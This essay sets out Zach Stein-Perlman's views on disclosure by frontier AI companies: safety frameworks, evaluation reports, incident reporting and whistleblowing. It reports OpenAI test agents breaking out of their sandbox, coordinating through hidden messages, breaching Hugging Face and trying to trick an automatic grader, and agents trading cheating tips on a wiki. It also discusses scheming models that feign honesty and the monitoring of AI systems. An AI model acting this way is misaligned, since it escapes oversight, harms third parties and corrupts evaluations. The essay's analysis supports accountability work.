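# Zach Stein-Perlman's views on transparency requirements for frontier AI companies

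## Zach Stein-Perlman and his case for disclosure by AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test those models for dangerous abilities, learn of accidents first, and mostly choose how much of this to tell outsiders. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, spent about a year and a half comparing what these companies do about safety with what he thinks they should do. He worries that powerful future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he thinks the companies should disclose much more, including test results, security goals, and their own estimates of how badly things could go.

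In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, Stein-Perlman judged California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, frontier AI safety measures that would compel some disclosure, too weak to matter much. But he deferred to experts he trusts, who were more optimistic, and concluded that both would be substantially good "for reasons I don't really understand".

### AI Lab Watch

Most of Stein-Perlman's writing on the subject is part of AI Lab Watch, a website he introduced on April 30, 2024. He ran it alone, without funding or a parent organisation, though friends gave advice and one of them did most of the web development. He listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer, then used public information to grade companies on them.

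An outside grader of this kind can assess only what a company lets outsiders see, so undisclosed practices, good or bad, don't affect its score. Soon after the launch, a reader said that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but he had no objective criteria for measuring it from public information, and he asked for suggestions.

He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. By July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) graded seven companies in seven categories, and none scored above 27% overall. Under the disclosure category, "Risk info sharing", companies should share information on incidents, risks and capabilities but withhold some research that would make models more capable. The category carried 8% of the total weight. That figure is poor evidence of how much he cares about disclosure, because the weights reflected how much signal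 the criteria gave as well as how much they mattered, and he called them largely judgment calls. He endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the rebuilt version, he described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

Alongside the scorecard, he kept a blog and a set of resource pages on topics such as the companies' commitments, lobbying and lapses of integrity. In a reply under *Akash's Shortform*, another writer's thread on the forum LessWrong, he said he wished people thought of such work as "evaluation" more than "criticism", and that noticing the good things companies do is often helpful.

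He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. Nine months later, Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for the site's newsletter, still showed that month's post on policy advocacy as the latest issue. He has since turned his attention to philanthropy, and *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) gives advice to a new grantmaker. In a note on donations, he named the congressional campaign of Alex Bores as his favourite opportunity. This choice is linked to his old subject, since *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (Neyman, 2025) identifies Bores as the RAISE Act's author, but the note does not give the Act as the reason.

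He has also returned briefly to disclosure at least once. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When reports on the incident came out, Stein-Perlman posted links to them and checked them for an update to OpenAI's earlier statement that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had said it would give details later. On a quick skim he found no update, and he was "somewhat confused" that the company could be using so much computing power for monitoring.

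### What a company can disclose, and to whom

Four items recur in his writing and in the laws. A safety framework, often called a responsible scaling policy or RSP, is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Evaluation results are the outcomes of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies usually report them in a system card (or model card), the document they publish with a new model. An incident report describes an accident or near miss involving an AI system, and a company may give it to a government, to other companies or to the public. Whistleblower protections are rules or promises that shield employees from retaliation when they report dangers or violations. They disclose nothing themselves, but they matter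 when a company's own account is false or missing and only its staff know it.

A company that discloses information voluntarily can choose the format and timing, and can stop. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to remove some of that choice by making disclosure a legal requirement.

It also matters who receives a disclosure. A system card is public, but a company can also share information only with governments. In its framework, as updated in early 2025, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Stein-Perlman quoted this among several passages and found the document "not very commitment-y". A company can also open its records to outside researchers or to an external auditor, which examines its risk assessment and reports on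 it. OpenAI voluntarily did something like this after the Hugging Face attack. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked on the incident for six days and then published a 91-page report.

Stein-Perlman treats these audiences as partly interchangeable. In *What AI companies should do*, a list of rough ideas he published in October 2024, he asked companies to publish their evaluations and the thresholds that trigger a response, or else have an auditor comment on them. He did not explain why an auditor's comments would be enough. In a separate note on publishing safety research, he observed that some safety practices work better when their details, or even their existence, stay secret. He suggested that companies publicly explain their general security goals and perhaps release a redacted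 summary by the people they hired to attack their systems.

His most demanding proposal is that, by the time AI systems can triple the speed of research and development, a company should present its risk assessment and deployment plans to external auditors and give them more information when they ask. The auditors would then publish a summary of the situation, the main problems, their own uncertainties and an overall estimate of the risk. The public would see the auditors' judgment but not all of the evidence behind it. He was unsure about this proposal, and said in a footnote that its benefit might be small if only one company did it.

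### Why a company should announce what it does

Stein-Perlman made the general case in May 2024, when he introduced the site's page on commitments. He argued that a company that has found a good thing to do should generally announce that it is doing it and, where relevant, demonstrate this. He said that announcing good actions draws attention to them, makes the company more likely to carry them out, lets it take credit, and helps get other companies to do the same. He also asked companies to explain their plans for various situations, publicly or internally, and to clearly distinguish these plans from binding commitments.

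The claim about follow-through is the easiest to check against events. In its safety framework, OpenAI promised to maintain a public scorecard of its models' risk level in each category it tracks. When it released GPT-4o in 2024, it said only that the model did not score above "medium" in any category. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, Stein-Perlman repeatedly remarked that the breakdown by category was missing. OpenAI later published the scorecard and a system card with evaluation results, and he cheered, though he found the card rather light on detail. Nobody has shown that his complaints caused OpenAI to publish them. But because OpenAI had put its promise in writing, an outsider could identify exactly what was missing and tell when it was published.

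OpenAI did worse on another promise. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, which means getting AI far more capable than people to act as intended. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI was not at all transparent about how it was meeting the pledge. He thought it broke the spirit of the promise by denying its Superalignment team the computing power, or even a plan for when it would come, though the literal wording might require nothing until 2027. OpenAI had followed the easier half of his advice by announcing a good action, and had taken the credit, but it had not demonstrated that it was keeping the pledge.

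Later evidence also counts against the argument. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, that the largest of them had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. This suggests that the effect of public promises is too small to rely on, though it does not refute Stein-Perlman, who claimed only that a public promise makes follow-through more likely. Companies may also copy each other's retreats as readily as each other's good deeds, which his short post does not consider.

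His reasons also depend on people paying attention, because disclosure can't bring a company credit or embarrassment if nobody notices it. AI Lab Watch was meant to help draw that attention, but he conceded at its launch that it was not on track to get as much as he had originally hoped for.

### Promises with conditions attached

Companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, and those that expect little danger have little reason to promise burdensome precautions. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests conditional promises, in which a company commits now to take a measure only if a particular warning sign appears. One of his examples is a promise to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape. In May 2024 he listed this among the good commitments that no company had made, along with any concrete commitments on external auditors and on protecting whistleblowers.

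In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman argued that such promises should satisfy both people who expect warning signs and people who don't. The first group gets a safeguard, and the second should think the promise will never burden them.

He saw a limit to this when it came to security. A company could promise not to create a very dangerous model until it can protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by a powerful state. He agreed that keeping such a promise would be enough, but he worried that strong security probably needs physical changes to data centres, which take a long time. A company that waited for the warning sign before starting this work would then either go ahead unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals raced on. He therefore wanted companies to start the work at once, whether or not they had made the promise.

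Some measures would be good if every frontier company took them but burdensome and ineffective for one company alone. Stein-Perlman argued that a company should commit to taking such measures if it gets assurance that all the others will too, and should explain what could give it that assurance. He named no particular measure, but a company might, for example, believe that delaying its next model for a long outside review would only give a competitor the lead. It could promise to accept the delay if every other frontier company does the same, and say that it would trust an auditor with access to all of them to confirm this. Such a promise means little among companies that hide their practices from each other, because the condition could never be met.

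### Responsible labs and the others

Stein-Perlman asks different things of different companies. His October 2024 list is for what he calls responsible labs ("lab" is his usual word for a frontier AI company), those already willing to make some sacrifices for safety. He thought most of the actions on it required little sacrifice and were important enough that such a company should take them even if no rival did. He wrote that requests to the other companies "should be more focused on transparency and becoming responsible".

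In a quick take from early 2025, Stein-Perlman's top priorities for a relatively responsible company were security and control, meaning measures that keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to subvert them. He roughly wanted irresponsible companies to have a great safety framework, which would turn them into responsible ones. He did not explain the difference at length. Presumably a detailed request for control measures is wasted on a company that will not implement them, whereas disclosure at least lets others see what the company is neglecting.

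The difference is one of emphasis, because responsible companies get plenty of requests for openness as well. They should publish their evaluations and results, keep policymakers informed about what AI can do, and "tell everyone" if they catch a model scheming, which means acting safe while it quietly works against safety measures. They should describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and state how likely they think it is. When Stein-Perlman drew up a separate list of requests for Anthropic, he explained that he had picked the company because it was the likeliest to listen to him, and that a list for any other company would contain most of the same items "plus lots more". (Within days he decided that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention.)

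Sorting companies this way is difficult because outsiders need disclosure to know which companies are responsible, so they can hardly excuse a company from disclosure for being responsible. A company's own opinion of itself will not settle the matter. Stein-Perlman also had little faith in the structures that might keep a company responsible. In early 2025, he advised modeling all the companies as doing whatever their leadership wants.

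Stein-Perlman does not apply his distinction between companies to legislation, so the following argument is an inference. A law that binds every frontier company alike cannot make different demands of different companies. It has to work on the least willing company it covers, and transparency is the main thing he asks of that company. A responsible company would lose little under a disclosure rule, since it should be publishing most of the material anyway. These are reasons to support bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

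But his list is also explicitly about what a company should do alone, and he noted that companies acting together can accept greater burdens. A law is one way to make them act together, so it could reasonably require more of every company than he would ask of one alone, including measures he hesitated over. He doubted that auditing one company would achieve much, and he did not confidently recommend that responsible companies voluntarily make outside whistleblowing easier. Both doubts weaken somewhat if every rival must follow the same rule, although some kinds of whistleblowing would still have drawbacks. On this reasoning, a law should require at least transparency, and a bill that requires nothing more leaves out much of what a law could achieve. That would fit his low first opinion of the two state bills, but he did not give it as his reason.

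## Incident reports and whistleblower protections

In 2023, the year before AI Lab Watch began, Stein-Perlman, Sebastian Lodemann, Štěpán Los and Moritz von Knebel wrote *Incident reporting for AI safety*, which collected what others had written about reporting AI accidents and added some recommendations. They wrote it quickly, said that they were not experts, and called the recommendations "mostly tentative and mostly underspecified". They did not all endorse every part of it, so it is weaker evidence of Stein-Perlman's own views than the lists he later wrote alone. He later graded companies partly on whether they share information about incidents, so he did keep the basic idea.

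### How reporting could make AI safer

The argument for incident reporting is that when an AI system causes harm or nearly does, public disclosure puts pressure on its developer to fix the fault. Other developers can look up what went wrong and how the first one responded, and avoid the same mistake. A developer that expects to report every incident also has more reason to prevent them. Better records may also teach policymakers and the public about the risks of AI.

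A company that reports an incident suffers most of the harm, mainly bad publicity, while everyone else shares the benefit. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and others on this point. This imbalance implies that companies left to themselves will report too little.

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. In a footnote, the authors distinguish harm from a released product, surprises while training or testing a model, and organisational failures such as security lapses. In another, they say they aren't sure which incidents companies should report, how, or to whom. This is a large gap because, without a definition, a company can easily decide that an embarrassing event isn't an incident.

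### The recommendations and where they came from

The paper calls for companies to report accidents and near misses to the appropriate government bodies and to each other, share intelligence about security threats, and agree on best practices for reporting. It quotes these recommendations from a 2023 expert survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Of the 51 experts who answered the question about reporting incidents, 76% strongly agreed and another 20% somewhat agreed. Of the 38 who answered the question about sharing security information, 53% strongly agreed. These figures show that the practices were already popular among the experts surveyed, but not that they work.

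The authors add that companies should explain how they responded to an incident and let outsiders audit their safety practices, including incident reporting. They say companies should also look for incidents by testing their models for undesired behaviour and monitoring how people use them.

They say governments can promote reporting by requiring it and making it non-punitive, and can make companies keep certain records so that nobody destroys the evidence. The fullest passage on government repeats word for word a 2023 list of policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser. The list calls for mandatory reports of certain kinds of incident, as in aviation, and would let a regulator keep many of these reports confidential while it tracks harms and close calls.

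The argument for leniency also draws on aviation. In the late 1980s, the US aviation regulator realised that fining airlines for violations they had found in their own audits would discourage them from reporting. It set up programmes that offer confidentiality or lighter penalties to those who report violations. Stein-Perlman and colleagues note that some critics see these programmes as a sign that the industry has captured its regulator, and that some evidence suggests the programmes fell short of their aims.

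Leniency and confidentiality also weaken part of the original argument, because a company that can report privately and without penalty has less reason to fear an incident than one that must report publicly. The regulator can still demand a fix, but other developers learn nothing unless the regulator shares the lesson with them. The authors do not say how to balance these effects, and the right balance probably differs between a near miss, which a company could easily hide, and an accident with outside victims.

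However, they say companies should not widely share incidents that could advance dangerous lines of AI research, or active security or misuse threats until someone has fixed them.

In 2023, the authors knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI company. At least one company, OpenAI, now has one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on critical safety incidents that covers reporting them externally. The company had a very serious safety incident two months later.

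### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents running on these models left each other messages in an internal service for distributing software, and exploited flaws in that service to get online. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. They used these credentials and other security flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems and download four private code repositories.

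Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The table follows the two companies' accounts, except for the August 5 entry, which comes from Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training get online without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
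| June 27 | An alert exposes agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of the software service | Its incident responders, and the next day the service's developer |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public; Hugging Face also reports it to law enforcement |
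| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff tell a conference that the trouble began in May | The public |

Hugging Face's disclosure partly worked as the 2023 argument predicts. OpenAI read it and got in touch the next day, though only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, which helped both companies realize they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI might have worked this out anyway, but the disclosure gave it something to compare its evidence with.

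The events of late June and early July look like the near misses that companies should report under the 2023 recommendations. On July 6, OpenAI told the software's developer about the security flaw, which fits the recommendation on unfixed threats. Under the recommendations, it should also have told a government and other AI companies what its agents had done. But a duty to report would not have helped much if the people in charge did not recognize that there was something to report, and OpenAI says its leaders for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It resumed the tests on July 7. In this case, OpenAI neglected the advice to look for incidents. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

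### What a useful report has to contain

The breach also shows that an early report can be misleading. On July 21, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later read the agents' messages and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

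The correction matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that can already produce them and are trying to fool the grader. To find this out, the researchers needed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had noted that voluntary databases of AI incidents usually lack this kind of sensitive material. The paper recommends finding an incident's causes by using logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used.

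By that standard, OpenAI's public report was useful but incomplete. In it, OpenAI gives a detailed timeline, names the safeguards that were off, and admits that early signals could have triggered a faster response. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. It also left out the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at the conference. Hugging Face's post-mortem was slightly shorter and included code and evidence from its systems.

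OpenAI partly made up for this by giving the transcripts to outside researchers, which Greenblatt called an excellent precedent. But the researchers' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. They did not assess the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, or check the claims in its report. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the part most embarrassing to the company, which is what its staff knew in May and June. The audit of incident reporting called for in the 2023 paper would have to cover that too.

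### Whistleblowers and non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024, AI Lab Watch listed good promises that no company had made. One, about whistleblowers, was never to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts in which people promise not to criticise a company) or otherwise discourage people from publishing concerns. Stein-Perlman made an exception for trade secrets and dangerous information.

That same month, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements of this kind or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI.

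By October 2024, Stein-Perlman was more hesitant about external whistleblowing. In *What AI companies should do*, he did not "confidently recommend" that responsible labs facilitate it unilaterally, because some forms have significant drawbacks and the benefits are smaller at more responsible companies. He still opposed non-disparagement terms in contracts and severance agreements, and wanted companies to have a good internal process for raising safety concerns. He also wanted them to encourage staff to discuss their views on AI risk, internally and publicly, or at least not to discourage them.

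He did not say which forms are costly. Leaked trade secrets are an obvious possibility, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* treats protecting them as a legitimate interest for lawmakers to weigh against public safety. His other reason presumably means that a responsible company has less to expose and is more likely to act when an employee complains internally.

The two posts are compatible on their main points. Stein-Perlman had doubts only about a company acting alone to help people contact a regulator or a journalist, and a company can drop its non-disparagement terms without doing that.

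Still, his position had softened somewhat by October. In May, the promise covered anything that discourages people from publishing concerns, with two narrow exceptions. In October, he asked companies not to discourage "certain kinds of whistleblowing", added "details unclear", and put this in a footnote of less important or more speculative ideas. His encouragement to speak publicly now excluded all confidential information. That exclusion almost certainly covers accidents that a company has kept to itself, which is where the public most needs employees to speak.

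Such a case arose in 2026. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and that the company confirmed this one only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents. Later that month it published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

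Insiders also revealed information about the Hugging Face incident before the company did. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) appeared a month before OpenAI published its detailed timeline, which supported the article's main claim. A company's slowness to notice an attack, or its silence about one, is hardly a trade secret. Letting employees speak had a large benefit in both cases, and the harm to legitimate secrets looks small.

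Stein-Perlman's hedge was about responsible companies and only some forms of whistleblowing, so this evidence doesn't refute it. But the evidence makes the hedge hard to apply, since a company that hides incidents will look more responsible than it is. Even a company with a good reputation can have bad contracts. Anthropic included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, though it never tied them to earned equity, and it began removing them in June 2024.

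Both companies have since updated their whistleblower policies, according to The Information, while lobbying against laws that contain such protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. But California and the EU now have whistleblower rules for frontier developers, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, so a company covered by those rules no longer has to act entirely alone. Stein-Perlman wrote "details unclear" about which concerns an employee may take outside the company and to whom, and that question remains open.

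## Safety frameworks and evaluation results

Unlike an incident report, which describes what has already gone wrong, a safety framework and evaluation results should let people outside a company judge in advance how dangerous its models are and whether it is ready for more dangerous ones. Stein-Perlman asked companies for both in October 2024. By summer 2025 he had read much of what they published and thought most of it was poor.

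### What he asked companies to publish

In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman asked companies to publish their evaluations, results and thresholds. He wanted companies to set the thresholds in advance at two levels, by deciding which capabilities are too dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and then naming the test scores that would show a model has them. He admitted that companies could not yet do all of this very well.

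Stein-Perlman recommended that companies aim to be able to protect model weights and code from the most capable state hackers within about three months of deciding to do so, and he wanted them to justify this goal publicly.

He also wanted each company to have a plan for AGI, meaning AI that can make top human scientists obsolete. The plan should cover how the company would use such AI, what it would build next, and what governments and rivals would be doing meanwhile. The company should publish the outline unless doing so would have serious downsides or undermine the plan. He thought it was a bad plan to solve AI safety perfectly and then hand everything over to a democratic process. He expected that safety probably wouldn't be solved until years after superintelligence became possible, and that by default someone else would build superintelligence unsafely first.

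Stein-Perlman suggested that when companies estimate the chance of the worst outcomes, they might give separate figures for what happens if governments take no major action and if the leading companies can't or won't sacrifice much for safety. These would be more informative than a single number because they would show how much a company thinks the outcome depends on other people.

Stein-Perlman saw his proposal for external auditors as partly a substitute for a safety framework, though he still wanted companies to make at least high-level conditional promises. The auditor proposal was one of only two items on the list whose cost-effectiveness he was unsure about. He didn't explain his doubt about auditing one company alone, but presumably the danger from unaudited rivals would remain.

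### Test results without explanations

In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted Stein-Perlman calling most companies' safety frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing". He also pointed out that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need for AGI by 2026, when its chief executive expected AGI. The article reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no system card.

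Stein-Perlman's main complaint that June, made in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually reported strong test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

His first example was o3, which OpenAI gave four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning it could barely distinguish between strong models any more. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless said that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not say how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it. Stein-Perlman thought the scores seemed to suggest that o3 was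 already dangerous, and that they certainly didn't rule it out.

OpenAI may have had a good reason. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to handle long tasks or keep learning, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. The commenter agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem. If this argument is right, a company could have made it in a few sentences of its report. None of the three companies identifiably replied in the discussion.

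Stein-Perlman also complained that the scores were often too low because of poor elicitation, or failing to get a model to show its full ability. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman noted that Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning. He called these examples cherry-picked, because companies disclose too little for a systematic analysis.

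He wanted companies to report their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds, and he thought this "should be easy". He also wanted better elicitation and some hard accountability, which he conceded would take more resources. But in the comments, he wondered whether dangerous-capability evaluations matter much. He did not expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or their decisions to train and release models. He allowed that governments might find them useful, but wrote, "I don't really see it".

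The companies soon changed their conclusions. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, as Stein-Perlman described in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Some of these models were newer than o3, so this doesn't prove that he was right about o3. The companies now relied on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that stops extremists from stealing the weights, so they needed to give outsiders evidence that these safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman also questioned the companies' claims about the safeguards.

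Others have since found similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, and called for more transparency where reporting was limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of its models automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in its report alone, but other evidence led METR to agree. Readers who see only the public report therefore can't tell whether a poorly supported safety claim is true.

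### xAI's framework

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI issued a safety framework covering malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). Stein-Perlman's response, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, focused on the loss-of-control rule, which allowed xAI to release a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask about the mammoths again without the marketing role, and record a lie if the two answers differ.

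Stein-Perlman argued that how often a model lies on MASK has almost nothing to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. The most worrying kind of model would act honest during testing so that people would trust and deploy it, and a test like MASK can't distinguish it from a safe model. He also thought a limit of 50% would be far too high even if the test measured the right thing. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model could lie 49% of the time, evade or refuse the rest of the questions, and still pass.

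xAI then exceeded even this limit. The week after publishing the framework, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In a follow-up comment on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman noted that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its own rule. It had argued in the model card that the model was less capable of harm than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. But the rule made no exception for weaker models or particular uses. The Information reported the violation and credited AI Lab Watch with pointing it out.

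When Stein-Perlman reposted his criticism on his own site, xAI had not replied and he had heard no disagreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him. The violation is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, since Stein-Perlman thought passing the test would have shown little about its safety, but it is better evidence of how seriously xAI took its promises.

He also noticed that xAI had changed its model card for Grok 4 without announcing it. The first version credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with some of the outside testing. Within two days, xAI had removed the institute's name but kept the claim that third-party testing showed the model was worse at hacking than a human professional. The card still gave August 20 as the date of its last update. Stein-Perlman said he didn't know what had happened but found it "somewhat suspicious".

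xAI (2026) has since issued a new framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026.

### How the scorecard weighed disclosure

Stein-Perlman's scorecard roughly shows how much he valued openness compared with other conduct. Each category adds points to a company's total, equal to the company's score in that category multiplied by the category's weight. The table uses the scores on AI Lab Watch in mid-July 2025.

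| Company | Score for risk info sharing | Points from risk info sharing (of 8) | Points from risk assessment (of 27) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.8 | 11.9 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 1.0 | 7.8 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 2.6 | 8.6 | 17% |
| Meta | 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 5% |
| xAI | 28% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1% |

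By September, when he stopped updating the site, the scores for sharing information had not changed, but Anthropic's total had risen to 28% and xAI's to 4%. Sharing information accounted for 2.8 of Anthropic's 28 points and about 2.2 of xAI's 4. xAI still finished far behind the leaders, and Google DeepMind came second overall despite sharing little. Disclosing everything he asked for in this category would have earned a company only 8%, so no company could do well without taking precautions.

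The 8% weight understates the importance of publication. Risk assessment, the heaviest category, also rewards some publication, and in the safety research category (14%) Stein-Perlman asked companies to publish their work and give outside researchers deep access to models. xAI's risk assessment score rose from 1% to 6% between July and September, after it published its framework and first model card. Publication may not explain the increase, because Meta's score rose by the same amount.

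Stein-Perlman's caveat that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" matters because the difference between 3% and 4% could come from a single judgment call. He did not soften his criticism of xAI's framework despite the company's higher September score.

### Later grades from other groups

Two later assessments by other groups also gave low marks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how each company planned to identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

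These figures resemble Stein-Perlman's, but SaferAI assessed what companies had committed to in their frameworks, whereas he mostly graded what they were doing. The study supports his low opinion of the frameworks. Still, the percentages depend heavily on how demanding the criteria are, so 18% doesn't mean that the median company had done 18% of what safety requires. The quality of the frameworks has also become more important since California made publishing one a legal duty.

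In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, according to Axios, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and it, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge, but its ranking is close to Stein-Perlman's from a year earlier. Both put the same three companies at the top, and even Anthropic's best marks fell far short of what he or the institute would call good.

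### Evaluators inside the companies

In his criticism of xAI, Stein-Perlman suggested how a company could prove a claim without publishing its secrets. xAI had said its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. He found this implausible, partly because Musk said soon afterwards that an engineer had taken the company's entire code base. If the claim was true, he wrote, xAI could share the details with an auditor, who would comment publicly on its security.

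In 2026, companies began to try arrangements of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. The companies approved what METR disclosed.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact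 certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had previously worked on worse terms. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked it entirely, though it redacted nothing. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it described in general terms what was missing. Deeper access probably makes heavy redaction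 more likely, since evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to hand over the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026).

This is quite close to Stein-Perlman's proposal, in which auditors publish their judgment but not all of the evidence. The timing also roughly fits. He wanted auditing in place before AI could triple the speed of research and development, and METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the two measures aren't the same. But readers of a redacted audit can't check whether the evidence supports its conclusion, much like readers of the company reports he criticised in 2025.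 The improvement is that someone outside the company has checked, so how far readers can trust the conclusion depends heavily on METR's competence and independence.

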